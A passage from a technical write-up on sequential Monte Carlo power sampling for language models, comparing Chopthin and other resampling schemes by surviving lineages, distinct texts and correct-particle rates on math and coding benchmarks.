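The same group's September study, *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, shows a similar gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it. It used 32 particles and ordinary left-to-right language models, with the square of the base model's probability as the target. In 13 of 15 settings, Chopthin produced at least one correct particle for a larger share of problems than systematic resampling did. When the answer was chosen by a vote among distinct texts, accuracy rose in nine settings, stayed the same in two and fell in four.

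When the study instead drew the final answer in proportion to weight, Chopthin did not consistently improve accuracy. This makes sense if both methods approximate the same target about equally well, since drawing by weight is the only one of these rules meant to sample from that target. The vote does better partly because it ignores the weights.

### Testing the lineage count

The number of surviving lineages reveals a loss that ESS does not show, but it also misses some problems. The next table shows four of the combinations that Ahmadi and colleagues tried with LLaDA on GSM8K.

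| Resampling | Lineages | Distinct texts | Problems with a correct particle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | 5.21 | 7.80 | 90.8 |
| Systematic | 6.21 | 8.43 | 90.8 |
| Multinomial with floor | 6.25 | 8.80 | 92.5 |
| Systematic with floor | 7.62 | 9.48 | 93.6 |

Systematic resampling saved one more lineage on average but didn't change the share of problems with a correct particle. Adding the floor to multinomial resampling saved nearly the same number of lineages and raised that share, so evidently it matters which lineages survive as well as how many.

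Samplers that keep the same number of distinct texts can also differ in how often they produce a correct one. In the September study, one variant made the same number of copies as Chopthin but then set all the weights equal, which gives the maximum ESS. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both versions ended with an average of 15.2 distinct texts, compared with 13.0 for systematic resampling. But standard Chopthin had a correct particle on 1.2 percentage points more of the problems than the variant. This result comes from only one setting, and the variant is a diagnostic that no longer preserves the target.

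Separate lineages can also produce the same text, because all the particles begin as identical rows of masks and two of them can make the same choices. On the MBPP programming benchmark, LLaDA had 10.36 surviving lineages but only 5.88 distinct texts.

A sampler that never resamples keeps all 16 lineages, but its weights become more and more uneven, and Azizi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they switched resampling off. Even with equal weights, a full lineage count doesn't rule out missing mass. In the type A example, 16 draws from the base model would have 16 lineages and an ESS of 16, but 99.8% of the time they would miss half of the target. A truncated decoder that can never write an answer opening with B would also keep all its lineages.

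A low lineage count can be correct. If nearly all of the target's probability lies on texts with one opening, and only one draft begins that way, a good sampler should delete most of the other lineages. The count is most useful as a warning to check which lineages the sampler deleted.

### A correct particle and the target

Like accuracy, the share of problems with a correct particle measures how well the sampler searches for answers, not how well it covers the target. These differ especially here because the self-rewarding target favours text in which the model is confident, whether or not the answer is right. Correct drafts kept only because of the floor may have very little probability under that target.

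Measuring coverage would require exact samples from the target. The weights here can't exceed 1, so rejection sampling may be feasible when answers are short or the model gives each token a very high probability. If each of 256 tokens has a probability of 0.99, rejection sampling accepts about 8% of drafts generated without resampling. At 0.95, it accepts only about two in a million.
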